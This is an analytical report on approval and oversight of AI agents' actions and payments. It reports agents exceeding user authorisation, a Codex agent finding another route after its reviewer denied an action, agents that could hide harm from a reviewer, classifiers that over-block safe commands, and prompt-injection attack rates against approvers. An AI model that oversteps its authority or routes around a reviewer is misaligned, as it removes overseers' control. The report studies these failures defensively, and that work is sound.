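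Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. The approver accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without an approver. One test also can't rule out other attacks. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an outside researcher's attack in August that worked in three of five runs.

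### Requests with unclear limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that left the agent to work out exactly what the user meant. One example was "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", on a computer cluster that was also running other people's jobs. A fixed policy determined which jobs the user had authorised the agent to cancel. Over 128 prompts about jobs, files, code branches and online services, the agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0%).

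In 51 of those 115 cases, the agent had edited a file inside the project, which auto mode permits without review. But the classifier also did badly on the actions it reviewed. It blocked 27 of 91 unsafe actions (29.7%) and 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%), so a block was almost no evidence of whether an action was unsafe. Retries of blocked commands somewhat inflate the figure for safe actions.

Auto mode helped with restarting online services, where the share of tasks completed safely rose from 43.8% to 59.4%. Across all tasks, that share rose only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

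The study used one agent model, invented tasks and the April version of auto mode. It did not test human approvers on the same requests, so it cannot show that people would have done better. But a user who knows which jobs are hers would have an advantage, because the classifier does not receive the output that lists each job's owner.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approver for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what it can change or reach, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside it. In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. The reviewer denied 7. Codex found another way to proceed in 4 of those cases, and the other 3 reached a person.

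| Test | Bad actions in the test | Bad actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at launch | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% of employees' safe actions |
| Apollo Research, after improvements | Synthetic attacks in real coding sessions | 7% | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
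| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 actions outside an unclear request | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions only | 91 of those 142 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

These rates cannot be ranked against one another because a miss rate depends on which bad actions a test contains. Ji and colleagues say that their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. In the camera purchase, an approver might refuse every order for a $400 lens and still be unable to tell which of two $45 cameras the buyer meant. To learn how often an approver would fail them, users need tests that resemble their own requests, and these tests all come from coding.

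### Checking what an action does

An approver may also miss harm because the wording of a command does not reveal it. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an approver called Caper that judges commands by their effects. Caper runs each command in a sandbox with no network access. Software records the effects, such as changed files or attempts to contact another computer, and gives a short report of them to a model, which compares the report with the user's request. Caper keeps the result if the model approves; otherwise it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

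The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems. On 682 coding tasks that could cause harm if the agent was careless, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. With no approval, it occurred in 19.7%.

Another test used 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly damages a file. Each task had a safe twin, with the same request and command but a harmless tool, to show whether an approver can tell the two apart or simply blocks both. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with the other systems.

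| What the same approver model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without seeing a command's observed effects, the approver prevented much of the harm, but only by refusing most of the harmless commands too. Giving it a prediction of the effects made it refuse more commands but did not make it better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. A weaker model benefited less from observation. With a report of the observed effects, it blocked far fewer harmless commands (4.9% instead of 53.9%) but allowed slightly more harm.

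Wu and colleagues tested their own system, Caper, partly on tasks they had built, and they revised the scoring of the 682 tasks to remove errors. Caper still did best under the original scoring, where harm occurred in 9.0% of its tasks, compared with at least 16.0% for each of the six existing systems. Auto mode was one of those six, but they ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so its results do not measure Anthropic's own product.

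Consequence checks look affordable. In the 682 tasks, a typical decision took about three seconds and cost a little over a tenth of a cent. That is small even compared with the price of a three-cent data query, and far less than the 18 cents of a person's time that a well-presented approval uses.

However, Caper can test only actions it can undo. It can restore a deleted file in its sandbox, but it cannot make a trial payment or send a trial email. In the camera purchase, the closest substitute for a test is Larkfield's signed checkout, which lists the product and the total before payment. An approver that reads the checkout can compare the order with the request without relying on the agent's description of it.

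### When the agent and the approver make the same mistake

A second check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. The chance that a harmful transaction gets through is

P(harm) = P(agent errs) × P(approver misses the error, given that the agent made it)

An approver can miss a much larger share of an agent's mistakes than of the errors in a general test. Suppose an agent places one wrong order in a hundred, and the approver misses 10% of wrong orders in a test. If it missed the agent's mistakes at the same rate, one order in a thousand would be wrong and approved. But suppose half of the agent's mistakes come from a misreading that the approver tends to share, and it misses 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It would then miss half of the agent's mistakes overall, and one order in two hundred would be wrong and approved.

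An AI approver may repeat the agent's mistake because models with similar training can misunderstand a request in the same way, or because the same misleading text reaches both. Anthropic found some evidence of the second problem. When it let the classifier read the agent's messages and the material the agent had seen, the classifier did worse at judging overreaching actions. Anthropic suspects that the way the agent described events influenced the classifier's decisions.

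In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex ran without restrictions and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, so about three in ten of the attacks that would have worked still did. By contrast, the reviewer missed only 0.7% of OpenAI's synthetic injections. Attacks that have already deceived an agent may well be harder for an approver to stop. However, the two tests used different attacks and perhaps different versions of the reviewer. Some harmful actions may also have stayed inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check them.

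None of these studies measures shared error directly. To do that, researchers would have to show one agent's mistakes to several approvers, some built on the agent's own model and some on others. Ji and colleagues' agent ran on Sonnet 4.6, the model that Anthropic's classifier used at launch, so shared misreadings may have contributed to the 70.3%. But Ji and colleagues tested no other approver, and the classifier's lack of information is an equally good explanation.

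#### Separate inputs and different models

One way to reduce shared errors is to give the approver different material from the agent's, as auto mode does. This protects the approver from persuasion but also withholds facts from it. For example, if the user never mentioned a particular job number, auto mode's classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the number in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this loss to resist prompt injection.

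The trade-off is less severe if ordinary code collects the facts. Anthropic has since begun to tell the classifier whether an upload's destination is public or private, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Similarly, a program could take the price, seller and product number from Larkfield's checkout and pass them to the buyer's approver. Passing on the shop's description of the camera would be riskier, because the seller writes it and could use it to mislead the approver as well as the agent.

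Using a different company's model should help with misreadings that come from training, but it does not help when neither model has the necessary information. In Wu and colleagues' first set of tasks, the five systems that judged from text used models from several developers, and harm still occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks. When two models from different companies received the complete code and a full record of what it had changed, they classified all 204 of the paired tasks correctly, three times each. For these tasks at least, the approver's information mattered more than its developer. However, the tasks had clear answers, and two models might still make the same mistake about a matter of taste, such as what someone's brother would like.

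Neither measure deals with an agent that deliberately hides what it is doing. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, and that Auto-review should not count as protection against this.

#### Fixed rules as a floor

The most dependable approach is to let the model refuse transactions but never authorise anything outside fixed limits. For example, the buyer could sign a mandate for one purchase of up to $50, with the payment side enforcing both the number of purchases and the amount. The model could then judge whether the present is suitable, and a mistaken approval would cost her at most $50. If the model could also raise the limit when it saw a good reason, any text that misled it would also determine how much she could lose.

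In this arrangement, the approver only adds refusals to those of the fixed rules, so it has to stop enough bad purchases to justify the good ones it blocks, but it does not have to be better than the rules. OpenAI's *Auto-review* similarly argues that the reviewer should complement, not replace, sandboxes, monitoring and an organisation's own policies.

The case for a model approver is weaker where no fixed rule limits the damage. An agent with access to a company's live systems may be able to do enormous harm with one permitted command. Auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than the hired testers did, but the testers were not reading carefully, and Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who does. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally still applies. A user can enforce this with a fixed rule that makes Claude Code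 ask her before running a given command, even if the classifier would have allowed it.

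## Harm that builds up across permitted transactions

Premise 4 requires a limit on the total harm that the machine checks miss. Many agents carry out long series of transactions, and capping each transaction does not cap the total. The camera buyer's mandate appears to guarantee a limit because it covers only one camera, for at most $50.

In a cumulative violation, every step is within the rules, but the steps together break them. Hossain and colleagues contrast this with a local violation, which a reviewer can recognise from a single request, such as a payment to a banned recipient. In their example of a cumulative violation, an auditor was supposed to receive "summary totals only". The agent had permission to read supplier invoices, write files and email the auditor, but the file it attached, report.csv, contained the raw invoice rows.

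A person approving one step at a time could reasonably let the agent read the invoices, then create a file, then email the auditor. Even the volunteers who saw a summary connecting the relevant steps approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations.

### A weekly limit that no shop can see

Suppose someone lets her agent order household supplies, with a limit of $50 per purchase and $200 per week. The agent misreads her stock list and places twelve $45 orders in one week, each with a different merchant. Each merchant can see only its own order, which is under the $50 limit, so it accepts. She has now spent $540, $340 over her weekly limit, although no merchant made a mistake.

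To enforce the weekly limit, the verifiers need a shared counter, a running total that they consult before every purchase. If T is the total so far this week and a is the price of the new order, the rule is

accept = (a ≤ 50) ∧ (T + a ≤ 200)

The first four orders bring T to $180. The fifth would bring T to $225, so the counter stops that order and the seven after it. She still has $180 worth of supplies she may not need, but that is within the amount she agreed to risk.

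The counter has to reserve the amount of an order before approving it. Suppose the running total T is $135 and two merchants ask about $45 orders at the same moment. If the counter records only completed payments, it will approve both, because each order alone would bring the total to $180, which is within the limit. Both orders together bring it to $225, which is over the limit. If the counter reserves $45 for the first order, it will refuse the second, and it can release the reservation if the first sale isn't completed.

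The definition of a week matters too. If the total resets at midnight on Sunday, the agent can spend $180 just before midnight and another $180 just after. Limiting spending over any seven consecutive days prevents this, but the counter must store the date of each purchase.

Several parties could keep the counter.

| Keeper | What it would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The bank that issued the card | Little that it does not already see | It cannot see payments from other banks' cards |
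| The agent's provider | Purchases it probably sees already | The limit depends on the company whose agent it is meant to restrain |
| A separate service for all cards | The amount and time of every purchase | An outage affects every purchase |
| A smart contract or escrow account | Payments, which may be public on a blockchain | The principal must deposit money in advance |

For someone with one card, the bank is the best choice. If she has cards from three banks, she could avoid sharing information by giving each bank a third of the $200 limit. But each bank would then allow only one $45 order, so the agent could make three purchases instead of four. A separate service would avoid this problem. It would need only the mandate and cost of each order, not what she bought or where, though amounts and times can still reveal a good deal about someone's habits.

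Mao and colleagues describe another way to limit the total. In the Machine Payments Protocol, which the payments company Stripe developed with the blockchain Tempo, an agent can pay by signing vouchers against money held in escrow. An agent with a $200 deposit cannot spend $540, whatever the merchants check. The vouchers add almost no delay, because the agent need not record each one on the blockchain. The protocol suits a stream of payments to one data service better than orders from twelve shops, which might each need a separate deposit.

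A bank's counter should add little delay, since the bank has to respond to the payment request anyway. A separate service would add a trip across the network. Nobody would notice that delay on a detergent order, but it could matter to an agent making hundreds of purchases a second. It is harder to decide what to do when the counter can't be reached. Refusing every order leaves the principal without supplies, while accepting every order removes her weekly limit.

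### Tracking where data came from

A counter works for money because dollars add up. It would not have helped with the invoices, because a single email was enough to do the harm. A check needs the attachment's history to detect that violation.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps this history. A recorder outside the agent logs each use of a tool and its effects, without relying on the agent's description of what it did. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor links it to everything the agent used to make it. If L(z) is the set of sources behind a file z, and the agent makes a new file z′ from files z₁ to zₖ, then

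L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file inherits every source of the old ones, so the agent cannot remove the raw invoices from the history of report.csv by renaming or copying it. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's instructions. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the records are incomplete, "unknown".

Knowing which data a file came from is not enough to decide the invoice case, because the totals that the auditor is supposed to receive come from the raw rows too. The monitor therefore also has to check how the agent made the file.

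The researchers tested the monitor at 120 points where an agent was about to commit a violation. It detected 107 (89.2%), missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It found 95.0% of local violations but only 86.2% of cumulative ones. They also used two small language models as agents and had the monitor block an action whenever it detected a violation or returned "unknown".

| Agent's model | Gate | Attack runs that ended in an unauthorised effect | Harmless runs completed |
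|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 (5.0%) | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 (48.3%) | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 (5.8%) | 106 of 120 |

The gate prevented most of the harm, but each agent lost four harmless tasks. It made no extra calls to an AI model and added a median of 24 milliseconds per check.

The full monitor found 69 of the 80 cumulative violations. It found 48 without the links between files and their sources, 16 without any memory of earlier steps, and 30 when it no longer compared actions with the user's own instructions. That last change also raised its false alerts on harmless actions from 5 to 15 out of 120. A general warning about sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for the user's own instructions about it.

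These results come from favourable conditions. The 120 violations were scripted variations on 24 attacks, and half of the test cases were violations. If only one action in a thousand were a violation, the same error rates would produce over 400 false alerts for every nine correct ones. The monitor also needs a record of everything the agent does. When the researchers withheld part of the record, it found only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown case cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. A company might be able to keep a full record if its agent works entirely inside its own systems, but a person whose agent moves between her email, several shops and an outside document service probably could not.

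Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person instead of blocking them, and stating what evidence is missing. This would be a form of step-up approval, which AP2 also allows when a shop's software cannot test a constraint.

### Limits passed from one agent to another

When an agent divides a task among other agents, their combined limit can exceed its own. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator lets a second agent receive no more authority than the first one had. That rule is sensible for each handover, but it does not limit the total. An agent with a $200 budget could give three helpers $200 each without breaking the rule, and the helpers could then spend $600. If each helper did the same with three more, the nine agents at the end of the chain could spend $1,800. To keep the total at $200, the first agent must either divide the budget among its helpers or make them all spend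 from one shared limit.

Instructions can also change as they pass from agent to agent. In a small experiment reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes. After each rewrite, they tested how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which someone checking a single rewrite could easily overlook.

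GPT-3.5 is an old model, and rewriting an article as a joke can cause errors that forwarding an order would not, so newer agents may lose much less information. A signed mandate also protects the limits written in it, such as the maximum of 5,000 cents, but not instructions the principal gave only in ordinary language. If she asks for "a present for my brother, who has enough gadgets", the third agent in the chain may receive only "a present for a man, up to $50".

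Harmful instructions can spread along the same routes. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which one manipulated image spread through up to a million agents as they exchanged messages. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the number of agents. For example, if the number of affected agents doubled at each step, it would reach a million in about 20 steps. The agents could have permission to send every message in such a chain.

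### One mistake made for many principals

Harm can build up across principals as well as for a single one, because the same model may act for many of them. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, since only well-funded companies can afford to build the most advanced ones, but they note that some newer developers have produced competitive models more cheaply.

Suppose 100,000 people each let an agent make one $50 purchase, and each order has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated, about 1,000 people receive the wrong thing, and their combined loss will usually be between $47,000 and $53,000. Now suppose that all the risk comes from one possible fault, such as an update that would make every copy of the agent misread the same catalogue. Then there is a 1% chance that all 100,000 people lose their money, $5 million in total, and otherwise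 nobody loses anything.

The average loss is $50,000 in both cases, and each buyer faces the same risk. But the difference matters to a bank that has promised refunds, or to a shop that suddenly has to take back 100,000 parcels, because a cap that keeps each principal's loss small can still leave the bank or shop with a large one.

Per-transaction approval also has a benefit that a study of individual reviewers would miss. If all 100,000 buyers had to approve their orders and only 14% refused the wrong ones, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the provider would still see 14,000 refusals, a very strong sign that something had gone wrong. But asking just one buyer in a hundred would produce about 140 refusals, which would also be enough to reveal the problem. The provider could then stop the remaining orders if it had held them until those answers arrived.

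Hammond and colleagues recommend using a variety of models, watching for agents that behave alike, and introducing updates gradually. Gradual updates are probably the easiest of these for a single provider to adopt. If the provider gave the faulty update to 1% of buyers first and checked the results, the fault would cost at most $50,000.

### Markets in which agents react to each other

Agents can also cause harm together without making the same mistake, because one agent's transaction changes the conditions for the next. Hammond and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated traders were reacting to prices that other automated traders had just moved. Later research concluded that the fastest trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it. Checking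 each trade separately would have turned up little reason to refuse it.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied such effects in shopping by simulating a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. If a customer wanted a certain dish from a restaurant with live music, for example, her agent searched for restaurants, questioned their agents, received offers and paid for one.

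The buying agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and they rarely chose the third. Customers also did worse when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Their total benefit, measured as the value of what they wanted minus what they paid, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

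A purchase like this could easily satisfy a mandate. The buyer gets a meal at a permitted price, and a slightly better offer arrives a moment too late. But if most buyers' agents behave this way, a restaurant gains more from answering quickly than from improving its food or lowering its prices. Bansal and colleagues infer this from the buyers' choices. They did not observe restaurants starting to favor speed over food or prices, because no agent in their market could learn from earlier sales.

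The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Some models in the study already resisted deception well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by fake awards, invented reviews and prompt injections in the businesses' descriptions, while some prompt injections redirected all payments made by weaker models.

*When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) gives reason to be cautious about any figures from simulated markets. It examines a simulation in which protective rules seemed to help buyers a great deal. Much of the effect depended on the software around the models. Changing the sellers' incentives did not change their profits in a consistent direction, so it is hard to interpret the sellers as businesses pursuing profit. When simple scripts replaced the sellers, the rules increased the total benefit only if the sellers had a particular way of destroying value.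 Otherwise the rules moved benefits from one side to the other or reduced them.

The simulations therefore show how a market of agents could go wrong, but not how likely or costly this would be. Financial markets, where programs have traded with one another for decades, offer better evidence of actual losses.

### Knight Capital's missing total

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because a program kept sending orders that customers no longer needed. No AI model was involved. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the cause was a counter that had stopped working (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

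Knight's program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. An old part of the program, Power Peg, originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its computers. In 2005 the company moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

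In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new software to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg. It kept sending small orders after the customers' orders were complete, because another part of Knight's system recorded their completion and did not pass that information to Power Peg.

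The program turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. The exchanges accepted the orders, although the SEC later found that Knight had failed to mark many of the sales as short sales, which the rules require when a seller does not own the shares.

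Having a person approve each trade would not have been practical. At ten seconds per trade, one person would have needed more than a year to review them all. A person could have reviewed the 212 customer orders, but they were genuine, so a careful reviewer would have approved them all.

A working limit on the total could have stopped the losses early. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it had not connected that limit to the program that sent orders. Its monitoring tool issued no automatic alerts, so people had to notice problems themselves. The tool also displayed positions without their limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

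Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Staff did not usually read messages of that type, and nobody acted on them.

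### The limits that US rules require

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this in 2010. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that reject certain orders before they reach it. Several of its requirements would also make sense for an agent's purchases (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

| What the rule requires of a broker | A counterpart for the household supplies |
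|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total set in advance | Refuse the fifth $45 order |
| Reject orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, singly or over a short period | Enforce the $50 cap and limit the number of orders per hour |
| Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Hold a second order for the same detergent |
| Give monitoring staff immediate reports of completed trades | Notify the principal of each purchase |
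| Keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits | Have the bank, not the agent, apply the weekly limit |
| Review the controls at least once a year | Test regularly that the counter still stops orders |

The rule requires a limit on the broker's own total as well as on each customer's. A payment company could also limit how much all copies of one agent may spend in an hour. This would limit the combined spending caused by the faulty update that affects 100,000 people at once, which none of their separate mandates can do. It would also block some legitimate purchases on a busy day, so the company would have to decide how much unusual activity to allow.

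Knight's loss came more than a year after the rule's first compliance date, so the requirement alone was not enough to prevent it. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. When Knight reviewed its controls, it mostly confirmed that the existing ones worked and did not consider what would happen if the order-sending program failed.

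The National Law Review reports that SEC staff let brokers use tools from an independent company, or even from the exchange, for these checks if the broker examines the tools properly and keeps exclusive control. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, lists firms that did not understand how their suppliers' controls worked or let a trading venue set their financial limits. A bank that hired a contractor to count an agent's spending could make the same mistakes. At a minimum, it should set the $200 limit itself, as the principal instructed, and place five test orders of $45 to confirm that the contractor's software refuses the fifth.

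## Delivery, refunds and liability

A spending limit caps what an agent's mistakes can cost, but premise 4 also requires that the principal can recover from them. The buyer whose agent swapped two digits, for example, has a dummy security camera on her list. Larkfield ships the $45 order the same day, and the parcel matches the order exactly. Whether she gets her money back depends on how she paid and whether the law treats the payment as one she authorised.

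### Six questions about one purchase

To work out what went wrong with a purchase like this, *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) separates six questions that no single check can answer.

| Question | What it asks | The dummy camera |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Was the agent allowed to act? | Yes, the order was within the signed mandate |
| Execution | What did the agent do? | It bought one CAM-2014 for $45 |
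| Performance | Did the action satisfy what the principal had delegated? | No, she wanted a working camera |
| Attribution | Who or what caused the failure? | The agent swapped two digits and she missed it |
| Loss | What harm followed? | Up to $45, and perhaps return postage |
| Settlement | Who now pays, refunds or loses standing? | Still open |

AP2's checks answer the question of authorisation, and its signed records help with execution. They contribute much less to the other four.

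In the paper's central case, an agent with valid authority makes a valid payment, and an honest merchant delivers exactly what the agent ordered, but the agent ordered the wrong thing. In one example, an AI travel agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong week. The traveller cannot go that week, but the airline will still provide the flights as promised. Most refund procedures are designed for theft or for sellers who break a promise, so they don't fit this case.

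A refund of the price may also leave most of the loss uncovered. For example, a procurement agent might pay $40,000 for a part after wrongly deciding that it meets a specification. If the part then stops a production line, the stoppage may cost more than the part did. Some harmful actions involve no payment that a bank could reverse, such as when an agent signs a supply contract that gives up its principal's right to compensation, or emails invoices to the wrong person.

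### How far each payment method can be reversed

| Payment method | Can the payer get the money back without the seller's agreement? | The dummy camera |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Often, if the charge was unauthorised or the goods never arrived or did not match their description | Probably not, since the description was accurate |
| Direct debit in the EU | Yes, for eight weeks, without giving a reason | Yes, though she may still owe Larkfield the price |
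| Instant bank transfer | Usually not, once the money has arrived | Only if Larkfield agrees |
| Digital token on a blockchain | No, once the network has confirmed the payment | Only if Larkfield sends the money back |

A card dispute starts with the bank that issued the card. The bank can reclaim the money from the shop's bank, and the shop can contest this with evidence. The card networks usually give the cardholder about four months to dispute a charge. Their rules protect her well if the shop sends an empty box, but not if her agent orders the wrong item.

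The law on returns may help her more. EU consumers can return most goods they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason, so a buyer in Paris could send the dummy camera back no matter who made the mistake. That right does not cover flights. The United States has no general equivalent, so a buyer there depends largely on the shop's returns policy.

Faster payments are harder to stop as well as harder to reverse. An instant transfer in euros must arrive within ten seconds. In April 2026, the Council of the EU circulated the text of a new payments regulation. Under that text, a bank with good reason to suspect fraud must suspend the payment and normally has to ask the payer for information. For instant transfers, the bank does not have to notify the payer and decides from its own data.

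The payments with the strongest case for removing human approval tend to be the hardest to reverse. x402 payments move digital tokens, so a developer whose agent has paid for 1,000 useless data queries can only ask the seller to return her $30. The token's issuer may be able to freeze tokens to fight crime, but it does not handle refunds. The developer can tolerate this because she has capped the loss and because disputing a three-cent payment would cost more than three cents, but neither reason applies to a $40,000 part.

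Sellers lose money when payments can be reversed, since some buyers will dispute purchases they really made. According to Vixio, trade associations objected in August 2025 to a proposal that would have extended the unconditional refund for direct debits to every payment a merchant initiates. That might well have included purchases an agent makes while the person it acts for is away. The April text keeps the unconditional refund for direct debits only.

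### Payment released on proof

In escrow, a third party or a smart contract holds the buyer's money until the seller meets a condition. This suits irreversible payment methods, because the buyer can raise a problem before the seller has the money. If Larkfield never ships the camera, the buyer gets her $45 back. But as de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan point out, someone still has to decide whether the seller has met the condition. If the condition is that the carrier confirms delivery, Larkfield gets paid even if it ships a dummy camera.

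A machine can make this decision easily when an agent buys a data file. Suppose the seller publishes the file's hash and the order includes it. The seller delivers the file through the escrow service, because a dishonest buyer who received it directly could claim that nothing had arrived. The service's code computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the order. This comparison needs no judgement, and everyone who repeats it gets the same answer. A match shows that the file is the one advertised, complete and unaltered, but not that its data are correct.

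A hash cannot verify a translation, because nobody knows the exact text of a good translation in advance. If an agent pays $20 for a French translation of a contract, software can check that the text arrived on time, is in French and has the right number of clauses. The translation could pass all these tests and still reverse the meaning of one clause. Finding that error takes a reader who knows both languages, and two such readers may disagree about smaller faults. Some other services are easier to check because the parties can agree on an exact test beforehand. For example, they can agree on a set of tests that a programmer's code must pass, although passing them does not prove that the code is good in other ways.

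For work that needs judgement, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose a panel of checkers, which may include ordinary code, AI models and people. They rank the evidence a checker can use in six classes:

self-report < agent's signature < {witness, independent receipt} < hardware attestation < mathematical proof

Neither a witness nor a receipt ranks above the other, because they establish different things. The parties choose a minimum class, φ. If Wᵢ is a score for checker i's past reliability, the weight of its vote is

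weightᵢ = Wᵢ if all the evidence it relied on is at or above φ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the buyer of the $40,000 part sets the minimum at an independent receipt. This excludes a checker that relies on the supplier's own signed test report but gives a vote to one that relies on the carrier's receipt, although that receipt may show only that a crate arrived. Oddly, a checker that reads both the receipt and an inspector's signed statement loses its vote, because the inspector counts as a witness and a witness does not rank at or above a receipt.

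The paper's main guarantee is that the system never releases a significant payment on evidence below the minimum. The proof is short, as the paper acknowledges, because the system's rules already exclude such evidence. The proof assumes that checkers truthfully report which evidence they used. The guarantee covers the kind of evidence, not whether the decision is right, so a carrier's genuine receipt for the wrong part would satisfy it.

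The flights for the wrong week could get past the panel too. The system first turns the traveller's request into a signed agreement with criteria for success. If the agent writes the wrong week into those criteria, a booking for that week meets them. A checker could catch the error only by comparing the criteria with the traveller's original request, which the agreement would have to preserve.

A decision under this system is provisional until an appeal period ends, and payments must remain reversible until then. Payments in digital tokens would have to stay in escrow for the whole period. A supplier of expensive parts might accept that, but a seller of three-cent queries probably would not. Both authors work for Evolutionairy AI, which is developing the system, and they claim that commerce by autonomous agents cannot scale without such a mechanism. They offer no evidence for this, and ordinary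 online shopping grew very large with returns, card disputes and customer complaints.

### The mandate as evidence in a dispute

If the buyer complains to her bank, an investigator has to reconstruct the purchase. AP2 describes how to do this with the two closed mandates, any open mandates behind them and the two receipts. The investigator checks the signatures and constraints again, recomputes the hash of Larkfield's checkout and confirms that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If everything matches, the documents can serve as evidence of what the buyer and each company saw.

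The bank may have only half of these documents. The checkout mandate, which identifies the goods, goes to the merchant, not the payment side. AP2's specification says automatic retrieval would be very useful, but it leaves retrieval, storage and the rules for deciding disputes to others. A buyer who has deleted her agent's account might therefore need Larkfield to supply the evidence for her claim against it.

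Good evidence can help her. If Larkfield charges $60 for an order it signed at $45, or sends a CAM-2055 instead of the model on the checkout, the documents it signed show the difference. They also protect Larkfield from a customer who falsely claims that she never ordered a camera.

For the dummy camera, though, the list she signed is evidence against her, because it contains CAM-2014. The buyer of the $80 camera has a similar problem. The agent's provider probably holds the only copy of the conversation in which she set her $50 limit, and the provider may be the company at fault. She would have a stronger case if the provider had to keep that conversation and hand it over on request.

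The closed mandates are even weaker evidence, because the agent signed them. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan say an agent's signature shows "non-repudiation, not truth". It stops anyone from plausibly denying that the agent's key approved the order, but it doesn't show that what the mandate says is true.

Payment law protects people far better against payments they did not authorise than against payments they regret. A signed mandate is good proof of authorisation, so it can lead to a disputed payment being treated as regretted rather than unauthorised. That is the right result if the buyer consented. But if malicious software on the trusted surface showed her one mandate and signed another, she has to argue against evidence that appears perfect. A press of an ordinary "buy" button would have left more room for doubt.

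### American law on electronic transfers

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments, while credit cards have separate rules. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. If she reports it promptly, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, available on GovInfo, limits her loss to $50. Her bank cannot raise that limit by contract, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

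The definition excludes transfers made by anyone to whom the consumer gave her card or login, such as a family member or co-worker. She is fully liable for these transfers, even those she did not allow, until she tells the bank that that person's transfers are no longer authorised. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so software does not qualify.

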